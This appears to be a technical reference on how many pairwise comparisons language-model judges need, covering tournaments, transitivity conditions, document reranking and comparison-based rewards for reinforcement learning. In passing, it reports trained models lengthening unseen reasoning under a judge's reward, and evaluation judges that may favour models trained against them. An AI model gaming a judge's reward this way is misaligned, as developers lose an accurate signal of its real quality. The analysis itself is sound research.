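| 13 | 99.3% | 96% | 819 |

The fourth row uses Falahatgar and colleagues' idea of saving repeat votes for the later rounds, because an extra vote per match adds 32 calls in the first round but only one in the final.

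Comparing all pairs would not necessarily do better. If the best response has an 80% chance of winning each comparison and the other 63 are evenly matched, the best averages about 50 wins and each of the others about 31, so the best almost always has the most wins. But if the better response in every pair has an 80% chance of winning, the best averages 50.4 wins and the runner-up 49.8, so the runner-up often gets more wins by chance.

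The gains in the table require independent votes. Subramanian's tests showed that some judges return the same verdict almost every time, so calling one of them three times may leave the best response's chance at 26%.

The calculation is also pessimistic for questions with many correct answers, where any of them will do. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analysed this case. If a fraction q of the answers in one round are correct, and the judge picks the correct answer over an incorrect one with probability p, then the expected fraction in the next round is

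q + (2p − 1)(q − q²).

If a quarter of the answers are correct at the start and p = 0.8, the fraction that are correct rises to 36%, 50%, 65%, 79%, 89% and finally 95%. The same judge is far more likely to find a correct answer with the same 63 calls than to find the single best one.

This guarantee requires the judge to do better than chance on every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer, so one persuasive wrong answer can break it. Chen and colleagues also propose a league, which compares each answer with several randomly chosen others and picks the one with the highest average win rate. A correct answer can therefore lose to one persuasive wrong answer and still be picked.

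### Four conditions on preferences

How many comparisons a noisy judge needs depends on what its preferences between i and j, and between j and k, imply about i and k. Researchers use four conditions, each of which applies to every three responses with P(i, j) ≥ ½ and P(j, k) ≥ ½:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: P(i, k) ≥ ½.
- Medium stochastic transitivity: P(i, k) ≥ min[P(i, j), P(j, k)].
- Strong stochastic transitivity: P(i, k) ≥ max[P(i, j), P(j, k)].
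- Stochastic triangle inequality: P(i, k) − ½ ≤ [P(i, j) − ½] + [P(j, k) − ½].

The weak form guarantees an overall order but doesn't constrain how strong the preferences are. *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (2025) gives an example in which i beats j 90% of the time, j beats k 90% of the time, and i beats k only 60% of the time. This example satisfies the weak form but violates the other two. The three-response table near the start of this reference violates the strong form but satisfies the medium one.

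The triangle inequality limits how often i can beat k. If i beats j 60% of the time and j beats k 60% of the time, then i can beat k at most 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies both this inequality and the strong form of stochastic transitivity. For example, if i leads j by one point of reward and j leads k by one point, i beats j with probability 0.73, and j beats k with the same probability. Since i leads k by two points, it beats k with probability 0.88, which is above the 0.73 that the strong form requires and below the triangle inequality's limit of 0.96.

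*Maxing and Ranking with Few Assumptions*, by Falahatgar, Hao and colleagues, works out how many comparisons are needed under the strong form alone. *The Limits of Maxing, Ranking, and Preference Learning*, by Falahatgar, Jain and colleagues (2018), does the same for the weak and medium forms.

| Condition | Comparisons for a near-best response | Comparisons for a near-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | order K² | at least order K² |
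| Medium | order K | at least order K² |
| Strong | order K | at least order K² |
| Strong plus triangle inequality | order K | order K log K |

The entries omit the 1/ε² noise factor and the dependence on δ. The first two entries for near-rankings follow from the third, because preferences that satisfy the strong form also satisfy the two weaker forms.

The medium form is therefore enough for a developer who wants only one good response, while ranking all the responses with about K log K comparisons requires much more regular preferences. The weak form isn't enough even to find a near-best response. Each poor response may clearly lose to only one other response and be almost even with the rest. Showing that it is poor means finding that one response among K − 1 candidates, and there are K responses to check.

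An ordinary knockout also needs the triangle inequality, because without it small losses can add up to a large one. Suppose the best response is almost even with the upper half of the field but always beats the lower half. It may lose a near-tie to a response in the upper half, which may then lose a near-tie to one in the lower half. Each result is only a small mistake, but the winner is then a response that the best one would always beat.

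Falahatgar and colleagues simulated this situation with ten items. The knockout was supposed to return an unacceptable winner in at most 10% of runs, but it did so in 12% when the near-ties had a margin of 0.001 and in 26% when the margin was 0.0001. A sequential method made no such mistakes at the smaller margin. It replaces its current champion only when a challenger is better by a clear margin, so the champion never gets worse through a string of near-ties.

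### Why ranking can take K² comparisons

The quadratic lower bound for ranking under the strong form comes from hiding one informative pair among many uninformative ones. Suppose the top of K responses always beats the bottom one, and every other pair is nearly a coin toss, tilted imperceptibly towards the higher-ranked response. These preferences satisfy the strong form.

With a tolerance of ε = ¼, a ranking is acceptable as long as it puts the top response above the bottom one. Only a direct comparison between these two helps to identify them, because their results against every other response look like coin tosses. The method therefore has to try pairs until it finds this one.

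A method that has tried a fraction f of the pairs has found the right pair with probability f. Otherwise it has to guess, and the guess is correct half the time. Its probability of success is f + (1 − f)/2, so reaching 7/8 means trying three quarters of all pairs, or 90 of the 120 for K = 16 responses.

A near-best response is easy to find in the example, because every response except the bottom one qualifies. The triangle inequality also rules out the example, because the top response can't beat the bottom one every time if both are almost even with a third response.

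Nothing suggests that responses to a typical prompt look like this. But the bound means that no K log K method can guarantee a good ranking from the strong form alone, so a developer who uses such a method also relies on preferences adding up fairly smoothly.

### Rankings that depend on a few features

When responses have known features, even a complete ranking can take fewer than K − 1 comparisons. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) assume that each response has a known position in d-dimensional space and that a person prefers responses closer to an unknown ideal point. If the only dimension is length, for example, the ideal point is the person's favourite length. The framework also covers rankings by a weighted sum of features, θ · φ.

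Each comparison then shows which side of the boundary halfway between the two responses the ideal point is on. The boundaries for all pairs divide the space into cells, one for each possible ranking. The number of cells grows like K²ᵈ, much more slowly than K!. For 16 responses in two dimensions, Jamieson and Nowak's counting formula gives 6,701 possible rankings instead of 20.9 trillion, so the halving argument gives a minimum of 13 comparisons instead of 45. In one dimension, there are 121 possible rankings and the minimum is 7.

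Their method adds the responses one at a time in random order. Before asking about a pair, it checks whether the earlier answers already determine the result, which they do if the pair's boundary misses the cell that contains the ideal point. By the time it adds the k-th response, that cell is usually tiny, and the probability that a given boundary crosses it is on the order of 1/k². The new response has k − 1 possible comparisons, so the expected number that it still needs to ask is about 1/k. Summing over all K responses gives an average total that grows with log K, or on the order of d log K when the dimension d is included.

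Choosing the pairs adaptively is essential. With 16 responses in two dimensions, a random selection must include at least 114 of the 120 pairs to have a 90% chance of determining the exact ranking. Zhu and colleagues found that labels on randomly chosen pairs can still train a reward model efficiently. A reward model only has to estimate θ approximately, while an exact ranking has to order even the closest pair correctly.

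This method saves no comparisons when there are many features. If K is at most d + 1, all K! rankings are possible, so the features don't help to rank sixteen responses when there are fifteen or more of them. Language-model embeddings usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a developer would first have to find a few that explain most preferences. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements of the responses can require K − 1 comparisons. Jamieson and Nowak also give a version for judges that repeat the same mistake whenever they see the same pair. It finds an approximately correct ranking with about d log² K comparisons.

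Low dimension also limits the damage from false answers. In *Sorting from Counterexamples*, Alon, Moran and Moran study a related problem in which a learner proposes a whole ranking in each round and is shown one pair that it supposedly put in the wrong order. Each false report adds on the order of K rounds when any ranking is possible, but only on the order of d rounds when the ranking depends on d features.

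### Ranking documents

Search engines provide the most extensive tests of these schemes with AI judges. A fast keyword search retrieves perhaps 100 documents, and a language model then reorders them by comparing pairs. Here K is the number of documents. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*, tried three ways of choosing the pairs, asking about each pair in both orders and counting conflicting verdicts as a tie:

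- All pairs: each document earns one point per win and half a point per tie. For 100 documents this takes 4,950 pairs, or 9,900 calls.
- Sorting: heapsort, a standard K log K algorithm, uses the model's verdicts as its comparisons.
- Sliding window: the model compares neighbours from the bottom of the list upwards and swaps them when it prefers the lower one. One pass takes 99 comparisons and carries the best document to the top, and ten passes produce a top ten.

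Their measure was NDCG@10, a score out of 100 that rewards relevant documents in the top ten, especially near the top. On a 2019 benchmark, the largest of their three models scored 72.4 with all pairs, 71.9 with heapsort and 72.7 with the sliding window. On the 2020 version, it scored 70.7, 69.4 and 70.5. Ten passes of the sliding window take at most 990 comparisons, about four fifths fewer than comparing all pairs, with almost no loss in score, though the sliding window had the advantage of starting from the keyword search's order.

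A sorting algorithm stopped before it finishes can do much worse than other methods given the same number of calls. In *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) gave several methods a fixed number of calls to order 100 documents. With 300 calls, heapsort scored 23.0 and partial bubble sort, which is essentially the sliding window, scored 56.4. An adaptive method that Mohajer, Suh and Elmahdy published in 2017 scored 66.1. It uses small tournaments to concentrate comparisons on likely members of the top ten, and doesn't try to order the rest. With 500 calls, heapsort caught up, scoring 68.2 to the adaptive method's 67.0.

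Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues also found a way to deal with position bias using half as many calls per pair. Swapping the order of the two documents reversed their judge's preference on 20.6% of pairs. They asked about each pair once, in a random order, instead of asking in both orders. A single verdict can still be wrong because of the order, but the bias averages out over many comparisons, and the same number of calls covers twice as many pairs. The adaptive method then reached 68.0 with 250 calls.

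Over seven collections of documents, with no limit on calls, the savings had a price:

| Method | Average judge calls per query | Average NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search alone | 0 | 49.0 |
| Partial bubble sort, both orders | 941 | 60.4 |
| Heapsort, both orders | 1,409 | 59.0 |
| Quicksort, both orders | 1,669 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive method, both orders | 399 | 55.8 |
| Adaptive method, random order | 232 | 56.8 |

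The adaptive method matched quicksort with a seventh of the calls, but quicksort was the weakest of the three sorts. Partial bubble sort scored 3.6 points higher than the adaptive method but used about four times as many calls. Much of that gap came from a collection of arguments called Touché, where keyword search alone scored 44.2, bubble sort 42.8 and the adaptive method 27.2. A method that changes the starting order little has an advantage when that order is better than the judge's.

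Good starting information can replace most of the comparisons. *Quantum-Inspired Pairwise Ranking Aggregation via Active LLM Feedback* (2026) combines existing rankings with a few model verdicts. Its method scored 66.4 with about 27 model calls per query, against 65.8 for a pairwise method with 483 calls and 66.9 for a version of heapsort with 125. But most of the score came from the existing rankings. On the 2019 benchmark, the best way of combining rankings without model verdicts scored 69.6, five calls raised this to 70.1, and further calls added less than a point.

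In the heapsort from that comparison, the model picks the best of several documents at once. Picking the best of five gives the order of four pairs, while ranking all five gives the order of ten. *BlitzRank* (2026) uses all ten and infers more by transitivity, treating documents in a cycle as tied. But each call covers more text, as with SEAL's listwise judge.

### Calls that have to wait for one another

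Adaptive methods save calls by using earlier answers to choose the next comparison, so they have to wait for those answers. *JointRank* (2025) rejects ordinary sorting for this reason, and notes that all the pairs could run at once if the hardware allowed it. Li and colleagues measured a median of 1.89 seconds per call for GPT-6 Astra. At that speed, comparing all pairs of 16 responses at once would take about two seconds, a four-round knockout about eight, comparing each response with the best so far about 28, and binary insertion up to 93.

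In *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?*, Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues (2025) found that the best sorting algorithm can change when a developer counts model runs instead of comparisons. Quicksort compares many items with the same pivot, and those comparisons can go to the model as one batch. Heapsort usually needs one answer before it can choose the next pair. An algorithm that makes more comparisons can therefore need fewer model runs.

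### Picking the best of K answers

A developer can also improve a language model's answers without training, by generating several and using comparisons to choose one. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) did this with a knockout tournament among eight answers. In each match, a smaller model compared two answers on several separate criteria, such as logic and factual accuracy, and the majority decided the winner.

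One experiment tested tournament formats on 300 problems in which GPT-5.2 had to complete a chess move legally, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. The numbers of judge calls below assume five criteria, each judged with the two responses in both orders.

| Selection method | Matches | Judge calls | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 0 | 0 | 57.3% |
| Knockout | 7 | 70 | 70.0% |
| Swiss (opponents have similar records) | 12 | 120 | 70.3% |
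| Double elimination (out after two losses) | 14–15 | 140–150 | 72.3% |
| All pairs, most wins | 28 | 280 | 75.7% |
| Perfect selection | – | – | 80.0% |

Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of the signal in the full set of comparisons. It achieved about 69% of the improvement from comparing all pairs, with a quarter of the calls. Luck in the draw doesn't explain the remaining gap of 5.7 points (17 problems out of 300), because the knockout's accuracy ranged only from 68.7% to 71.3% across five random draws.

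The judges picked the correct answer in 87.9% of matches between a correct and an incorrect one. If only one of the eight answers is correct, it has to win three such matches, which it does about 68% of the time. When all pairs are compared, it can lose a match and still rank first.

Repeating the same question helped much less than using different criteria. With one general question per match, the knockout got 59.3% of the chess problems right. Asking that question five times and taking the majority raised this to only 61.7%, while using five criteria raised it to 70.0%. On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the knockout got 66.7% right with one question, 69.3% with five repeats and 82.7% with five criteria. Repeated votes share too many errors to give the gains in the 64-response calculation.

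Better selection can't help when every answer is wrong. With 16 answers per problem, GPT-5.2 produced no correct answer to 57% of problems from another mathematics competition, the HMMT. The knockout missed an available correct answer on only 1.1% of the HMMT problems but on 8.7% of the chess problems, so comparing all pairs could raise the share of problems answered correctly by at most those amounts.

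## How do training runs reduce the number of judge calls?

Training runs reduce judge calls by comparing each response with only a few of the others and computing rewards from those results. With 16 responses per prompt, the schedules in this section mostly take between 7 and 45 judgements, compared with 120 for all pairs. Each schedule loses some information about how the responses rank. It is hard to tell how much that matters, because most experiments change the number of calls and the form of the reward at once.

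### Why every response needs a reward

Many of the methods in the previous section looked for one good response, but training needs a reward for every response in the group. Most of the runs described here use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close relative. The model generates K responses to a prompt, the judge's verdicts give each one a reward, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

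advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all K rewards are the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Suppose a judge picked the best of eight responses without ranking the rest. If the winner received a reward of 1 and the others received 0, the winner's advantage would be 2.65 and each of the others would have an advantage of −0.38. The update would therefore discourage the second-best response as strongly as the worst. If the rewards instead fell in even steps from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst, the top four would have advantages of 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22, and the bottom four would have −0.22, −0.65, −1.09 and −1.53.

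Training needs new comparisons at every step because each update changes the model's responses. Comparison-based rewards also measure a response only relative to others in its group, so, as Yang and colleagues point out, developers can't use the training reward to tell whether the model is still improving. If the rewards are always spaced evenly from 0 to 1, their average stays at 0.5 however good the responses become.

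### Separate scores can drown in noise

Scoring each response alone would take only K calls. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that such scores stop working as a model improves, because responses become more alike and their scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 on a 0-to-1 scale. They had a judge score the same responses repeatedly and found that a response's score varied about as much between repeats as scores varied between responses.

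GRPO amplifies the judge's noise when responses are close in quality, because it divides by the standard deviation of their scores. Suppose the true quality of the responses and the judge's random error both have a standard deviation of 0.02. Half the variance in the scores is then noise. If the standard deviation of true quality falls to 0.005 while the error stays the same, noise makes up 94% of the variance. The division scales the advantages back up to the same size, so the model makes equally large updates in mostly random directions.

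Ranking the responses doesn't remove this problem by itself, because eight equally good responses still get rewards spread from 0 to 1 if the method forces them into an order. Comparisons help only if the judge is better at telling two responses apart when it reads them together.

The demonstration of bunched scores used a single prompt, and the training results are mixed. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, GDPO, the strongest method that scored responses separately, reached 40.6 after one epoch (a full pass through the training prompts), compared with 46.3 for the method that used all pairs. After two epochs, GDPO had caught up, with 50.7 compared with 50.6.

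### The schedules and their counts

The table counts each pair once, so judging in both orders doubles the numbers. A match is one comparison between two responses or, for groups of four, one joint judgement. The last column gives the number of rounds that have to wait for earlier results.

| Schedule | Judgements, K = 8 | Judgements, K = 16 | Fewest matches for any response, K = 16 | Rounds, K = 16 |
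|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 120 | 15 | 1 |
| Ring | 8 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| One anchor from the group | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Three live anchors | 18 | 42 | 3 | as responses finish |
| Swiss | 12 | 32 | 4 | 4 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 | 2 | 5 |
| Three random knockouts | 21 | 45 | 3 | 4 |
| Groups of four, two advance | 3 | 7 | 1 | 3 |

When the judge compares every pair of responses, a response's reward is usually the share of its comparisons that it wins. Each response is compared with all the others, so its reward doesn't depend on which ones were picked for comparison.

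### The ring

NVIDIA compared responses in a ring when it trained Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025. The judge compares response 1 with response 2, response 2 with response 3, and so on, ending with response 16 and response 1. This takes 16 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to cover every pair. Each response appears once in first position and once in second, so a constant bonus for appearing first raises all the average scores equally and cancels out.

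A ring would work badly if the reward were the number of wins, because each response could have only 0, 1 or 2 wins, and that number would depend heavily on its neighbours. With a perfect judge and a random arrangement, about a third of the responses would beat both neighbours, so at K = 16 the best response would share the top reward with about four others on average.

NVIDIA gets finer distinctions by having the judge score responses instead of only picking a winner. For each pair, the judge reasons about both responses, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). A response's base reward is its average helpfulness score over its two matches, so it still depends on the judge using the 1-to-5 scale consistently across pairs.

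The method uses the ranking score only when the two helpfulness scores are equal. It then adds 3.5 minus the ranking score to the first response's score and subtracts the same amount from the second's. If both responses score 4 and the ranking score is 2, they end up with 5.5 and 2.5, a gap of three points. If the judge had scored them 4 and 3 with the same ranking score, the gap would be only one point. Equal helpfulness scores can therefore produce a larger difference in reward than unequal ones.

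The comparisons determine only part of the final reward. With the base reward alone, responses quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning, which the judge never saw. NVIDIA added a bonus for responses that were shorter than the rest of their group, which made responses 30% less verbose without reducing accuracy.

In March 2026 the company went back to comparing all pairs for a later model, to get higher-quality training signals. It again used 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, with the same kind of judge and the same way of combining scores. Each reward was now the average of 15 matches instead of 2, which makes random error about 2.7 times smaller if the errors are independent.

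This stage of training lasted only about 30 steps, so comparing every pair took 460,800 comparisons, against 61,440 for a ring. At the GPT-6 Astra prices used earlier, that costs about $5,600 instead of $750. Paying 7.5 times as much per step is easier to accept in a run this short. The two models also differed in much of their other training, so their benchmark scores don't show what the extra comparisons added.

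### One anchor

An anchor, or pivot, is a response that the judge compares with all the others. Zhang and colleagues generate the anchor by having the model pick its most probable next word at every step, and sample the other K − 1 responses more randomly for variety. The judge scores both responses in each match. The method ranks each sampled response by its score against the anchor, and the anchor by its average score over all matches.

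The weakness of this schedule is that it never compares two sampled responses with each other. If the judge named only a winner, one anchor would divide the group into responses that beat it and responses that didn't. Scores or probabilities give finer distinctions, but these are harder to detect when the anchor is much better or worse than the rest. Suppose A has a reward of 1, B has 0 and the anchor has −3. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats the anchor 98% of the time and B beats it 95% of the time, a gap of only three percentage points. If compared directly, A would beat B 73% of the time.

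The anchor can also be a random reference response. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method for training on writing tasks, Writing-Zero, which gives a response a positive advantage if it beats the reference and a negative one if it doesn't. They criticise this as too coarse. The result also depends partly on which reference is drawn, though a response's win rate over enough random references estimates its mean win rate.

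### Several fixed anchors

Using more anchors gives more levels of reward. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference model to generate a set of anchors for each prompt and rewards each response by the number of anchors it beats, so n anchors give n + 1 possible rewards. Because the reference model is fixed, the standard that responses have to meet stays the same throughout training. But a model that improves enough will beat nearly every anchor, and its rewards will bunch at the top just as separate scores do.

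Comparing each of K responses with n anchors takes n × K comparisons, which is fewer than all pairs only if n is below (K − 1)/2. Wang and colleagues found that 8 or 16 anchors were enough for substantial gains, and that gains then levelled off, with performance flat or slightly worse by 256. They tested 8 and 16 responses per prompt, where even eight anchors take more comparisons than all pairs (64 versus 28 at K = 8, and 128 versus 120 at K = 16). Eight anchors save comparisons only in larger groups, such as 64 responses, where they take 512 comparisons and all pairs take 2,016.

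Self-competitive ranking rewards each response by the number of others in its group that it beats. The paper proposing it says this takes on the order of K log K comparisons for a group of K responses, but counting wins directly requires comparing every pair.

The baseline for both schemes is a common way of getting a number from a pairwise judge. It compares each response with one reference and uses the judge's probability of preferring the response as the reward. This works poorly when the judge reasons before answering. Its reasoning has usually settled the choice before it names the winner, so the probability is close to 0 or 1 even when the two responses are nearly equal in quality. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, for models that reason before they respond.

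| Reward | 3-billion-parameter judge | 8-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 30.5% | 33.2% |
| Judge's probability against one reference | 31.4% | 35.8% |
| Wins within the group | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| Wins over fixed anchors | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| Wins within the group, eight votes per pair | 37.8% | 40.0% |
| Wins over fixed anchors, eight votes per pair | 37.5% | 41.3% |

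Wang and colleagues attribute the gain from using wins to having the judge rank responses, which it does well, instead of scoring them. But the probability method made only one judgement per response, so part of the gain may come from making more comparisons. Using eight votes per pair requires eight times as many judge calls and adds one to two points.

In the runs that used eight votes per pair and based rewards on wins within the group, the method also removed cycles. Suppose A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. Each response has one win, so all three would get the same reward. The method first accepts the result with the widest margin, A over B, and then B over C. Together these imply A over C, so it reverses C's win over A. The responses now have 2, 1 and 0 wins, and the model can learn from the difference in rewards. However, the method treats every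 cycle as a mistake, including any that reflect real preferences.

### Live anchors

*Reasoning Arena* chooses its anchors while responses are still arriving. When the second response finishes, the judge compares it with the first, and it compares the third with both. It then compares each new response with the current best, median and worst, according to win rates so far. This takes 3K − 6 comparisons, or 18 at K = 8. Because judging overlaps with generation, fewer comparisons remain when the last response finishes.

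Win rates would make poor final rewards because responses face different opponents. A response that becomes the worst anchor is compared with many later responses, while an ordinary response may be compared with only three others. The method therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model to the results, which adjusts for the strength of each opponent, and rescales the fitted rewards to run from 0 to 1. A mild penalty keeps the rewards from becoming extreme when there are few results. The model also gives each response a single score, so the final ranking has no cycles. The anchors can be unreliable early on, when the running win rates are based on only one or two matches.

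The same study avoided more judge calls by judging fewer groups. Its tasks were mainly mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The judge compared the eight responses in a group only when all were correct or all were wrong, because the program then gave them equal rewards, which left GRPO without a training signal.

| Rewards | Groups judged | Judge calls per judged group | Judge calls per group, averaged over all | Average score |
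|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker only | 0% | 0 | 0 | 46.3 |
| All pairs in every group | 100% | 28 | 28 | 51.6 |
| Checker, with all pairs when it gives no signal | 45% | 28 | 12.5 | 53.5 |
| Checker, with live anchors when it gives no signal | 43% | at most 18 | 7.7 | 53.9 |

Limiting the judge to these groups cut the calls by 55% and raised the score by 1.9 points. Live anchors cut the remaining calls by 38% with almost no change in the score, but training steps took 25% longer on average than with all pairs. Response length also affects step time, so the difference may not come from the schedule. Both schedules were still faster than using the answer checker alone, which threw away about half the generated responses.

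The length of the reasoning also limits how many comparisons are practical. Two full reasoning traces can exceed 160,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the judge reads the shorter reasoning that the model writes alongside its answer.

### Brackets and Swiss rounds

A knockout tournament among K responses needs only K − 1 comparisons, but it ranks the losers badly. With eight responses in a random draw, the two best have a one in seven chance of meeting in the first round, in which case the second-best is eliminated in the same round as the weakest. The two best meet before the final 43% of the time.

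Seeded single elimination is meant to prevent this by adding another K − 1 comparisons before the knockout starts. The judge compares every other response with the anchor, and the results determine the seeding, with the top seed facing the bottom one. If the seeding is right, the two best responses can't meet before the final. Responses eliminated later rank higher, and average scores across all matches break ties between those eliminated in the same round. The reward then falls in equal steps from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst.

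Double elimination uses a similar number of comparisons but removes a response only after two losses, so one wrong verdict alone can't eliminate it. The draw is random, however, so two strong responses can still meet early, leaving one of them a single loss from elimination.

A Swiss tournament eliminates no responses. It runs for log₂ K rounds, where K is the number of responses, and each round pairs responses with the same record. After three rounds with eight responses, one has three wins, three have two, three have one, and one has none. The sum of each response's opponents' wins breaks the ties, so the order of the six responses in the middle depends largely on which opponents they happened to be paired with.

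Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of these schedules. The model planned trips using tools such as map searches and train timetables. The judge read the model's reasoning and tool use as well as its final answer, and judged every pair in both orders. The table shows how often the trained models' plans beat reference plans written by stronger commercial models.

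| Schedule, K = 8 | Comparisons | Judge calls | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | – | 16.4% |
| One anchor | 7 | 14 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 24 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | 14 | 28 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 28 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 56 | 32.9% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded elimination is nearly as accurate as all pairs with half the judge calls. The breakdown by task makes this much less certain, because almost all of the average advantage over the single anchor comes from one of the five tasks, searching for nearby places. On that task, seeded elimination won 69.9% of the time, all pairs 66.3% and the single anchor 41.3%. On the other four, the anchor averaged 24.4% with seven comparisons per prompt, about the same as all pairs with 28 (24.5%). Swiss averaged 24.6% and seeded elimination 23.2%.

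The test set is also small, with 50 requests of each kind. An average win rate near 30% over 250 requests has a standard error of about three points, so chance could account for much of the five-point range in the table. The experiment measured only the trained models' performance, which indirectly tests how closely each schedule's rankings matched those from all pairs.

The difference between tournaments and separate scores was much larger. With 16 responses per prompt, seeded elimination reached 41.8% on the travel tasks, while GRPO with separate scores stayed at 16.4%, no better than before training. On research reports, seeded elimination reached 64.3% and GRPO 25.2%, counting only finished answers. The tournament-trained model finished 99% of the time and the GRPO model 17%. On three writing benchmarks, seeded elimination averaged 80.3 and GRPO 73.6.

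Part of this gap may arise because the judge received only the final answer when scoring responses separately, but also received the reasoning and tool calls in the tournaments. The judge used in training was also one of the two that evaluated the travel and research tasks, so those evaluations could favour models trained to score well with it. The evaluation judges agreed with people 73.9% of the time.

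### Repeated knockouts and small groups

Yang and colleagues run several knockouts on the same responses, with a new random draw each time. A response earns one point per win, and they rescale its total to between 0 and 1. One knockout among eight responses leaves four with no points, but repeating it gives unlucky responses other opponents. Repeats help mainly by creating new pairings, because the judge runs at temperature zero and gives almost the same verdict each time it compares the same pair.

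| Reward, K = 8 | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Score after one epoch | Score after two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 hours | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.3 | 50.6 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that three knockouts used 25% fewer calls than all pairs, took 23.5% less time and scored six points higher after one epoch. After two epochs, however, three knockouts scored 2.8 points lower than all pairs. Each result comes from a single training run, and scores rise and fall as the number of knockouts increases, so differences of several points may be due to chance. Repeated evaluations of the same trained models gave almost identical scores, but that doesn't show how much scores would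 vary between training runs.

In another version, the judge reads four responses at once and picks two to advance, until only two remain. With eight responses, this takes three calls, in which the judge reads 12 responses in total, compared with 56 for all pairs. Four responses get no points, two get one point each, and the two finalists get two each. Even with only three levels of reward, this version scored 48.8 after one epoch and 53.1 after two, ahead of all pairs both times. Running it eight times took 24 calls and scored 41.2 and then 55.1, which again suggests that these results vary a lot.

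Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, also use joint judgements of several responses as rewards. They first train the judge by reinforcement learning on responses sampled from the model it will later judge. This worked better than training it on responses from other sources, and better than prompting a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, to judge without further training. If a smaller trained judge can replace a larger one, a developer can reduce the price of each call as well as the number of calls.

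### Comparisons with equal numbers of calls

Only two of these experiments include schedules that use the same number of calls on the same number of responses. In one, Zhang and colleagues compared seeded elimination with double elimination, using 14 comparisons for each. Seeding did 2.3 points better, a difference that chance could explain. The result suggests at most that using seven comparisons to seed the draw works as well as using seven to give losing responses a second chance.

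Yang and colleagues compared four knockouts with all pairs, using 28 judge calls for each. The two were level after one epoch, and four knockouts were 4.5 points ahead after two. When a different judge evaluated the models from the first epoch, four knockouts led 43.1 to 35.5. On a medical benchmark, all pairs led 51.7 to 51.1.

Even with the same number of judge calls, these two methods give different rewards for the same ranking. With a perfect judge, the best of eight responses wins every knockout and earns three points. The second-best earns 1.43 points on average, because it sometimes meets the best response before the final. After rescaling, the second-best response averages about 0.48 and the third-best about 0.33, compared with 0.86 and 0.71 when all pairs are judged. Knockouts therefore concentrate the reward on the best response, which could help or hurt training regardless of how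 accurately they rank the group. A test of the schedule alone would convert both sets of results into rankings and give a particular rank the same reward under both methods.

A schedule with fewer comparisons also lets a developer judge more responses with about the same number of judge calls. Zhang and colleagues' seeded elimination takes 30 comparisons for 16 responses, while comparing all pairs of eight responses takes 28. The group of 16 reached a win rate of 41.8%, against 32.9% for the group of eight. This time the gain didn't depend on the search task, since the averages on the other four tasks were 35.7% and 24.5%. However, the model had to generate twice as many responses, each a full plan with several tool calls.

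## What does scoring each response alone leave out?

When a model scores each response alone, the score can't depend on which other response it is compared with. A scalar reward model therefore needs only 16 evaluations to determine all 120 preferences among 16 responses. But it can't represent cyclic preferences, and it distorts some preferences that have no cycles. A pairwise judge avoids both limits but needs one call per pair. The evidence is mixed on whether its judgments are also more accurate.

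### How K numbers fill the matrix

With 16 responses, the matrix has 120 free entries, but a Bradley-Terry model has only 15 free parameters. The odds of each of 15 responses beating the sixteenth determine the other 105 entries, because the model sets the odds that A beats C to the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. For K responses, the model fixes (K−1)(K−2)/2 entries that real judges could have filled in differently.

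### What happens to a cycle

No set of rewards can match the cycle from the opening section, in which judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time.

Bradley-Terry training finds the rewards for which each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual average. If judges compare every pair equally often, each response in the cycle wins 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 of its two matches on average. Equal rewards also predict 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 win, so they are the best fit, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. A developer looking at those predictions would conclude that judges can't tell the responses apart, even though the judges have a clear preference in every pair.

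Random noise in the labels will usually push the fitted rewards slightly apart, producing a strict order. Three of the six possible orders get two of the three pairs right, and the other three get one. On average, the six orders get half the pairs right. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing on cyclic preferences.

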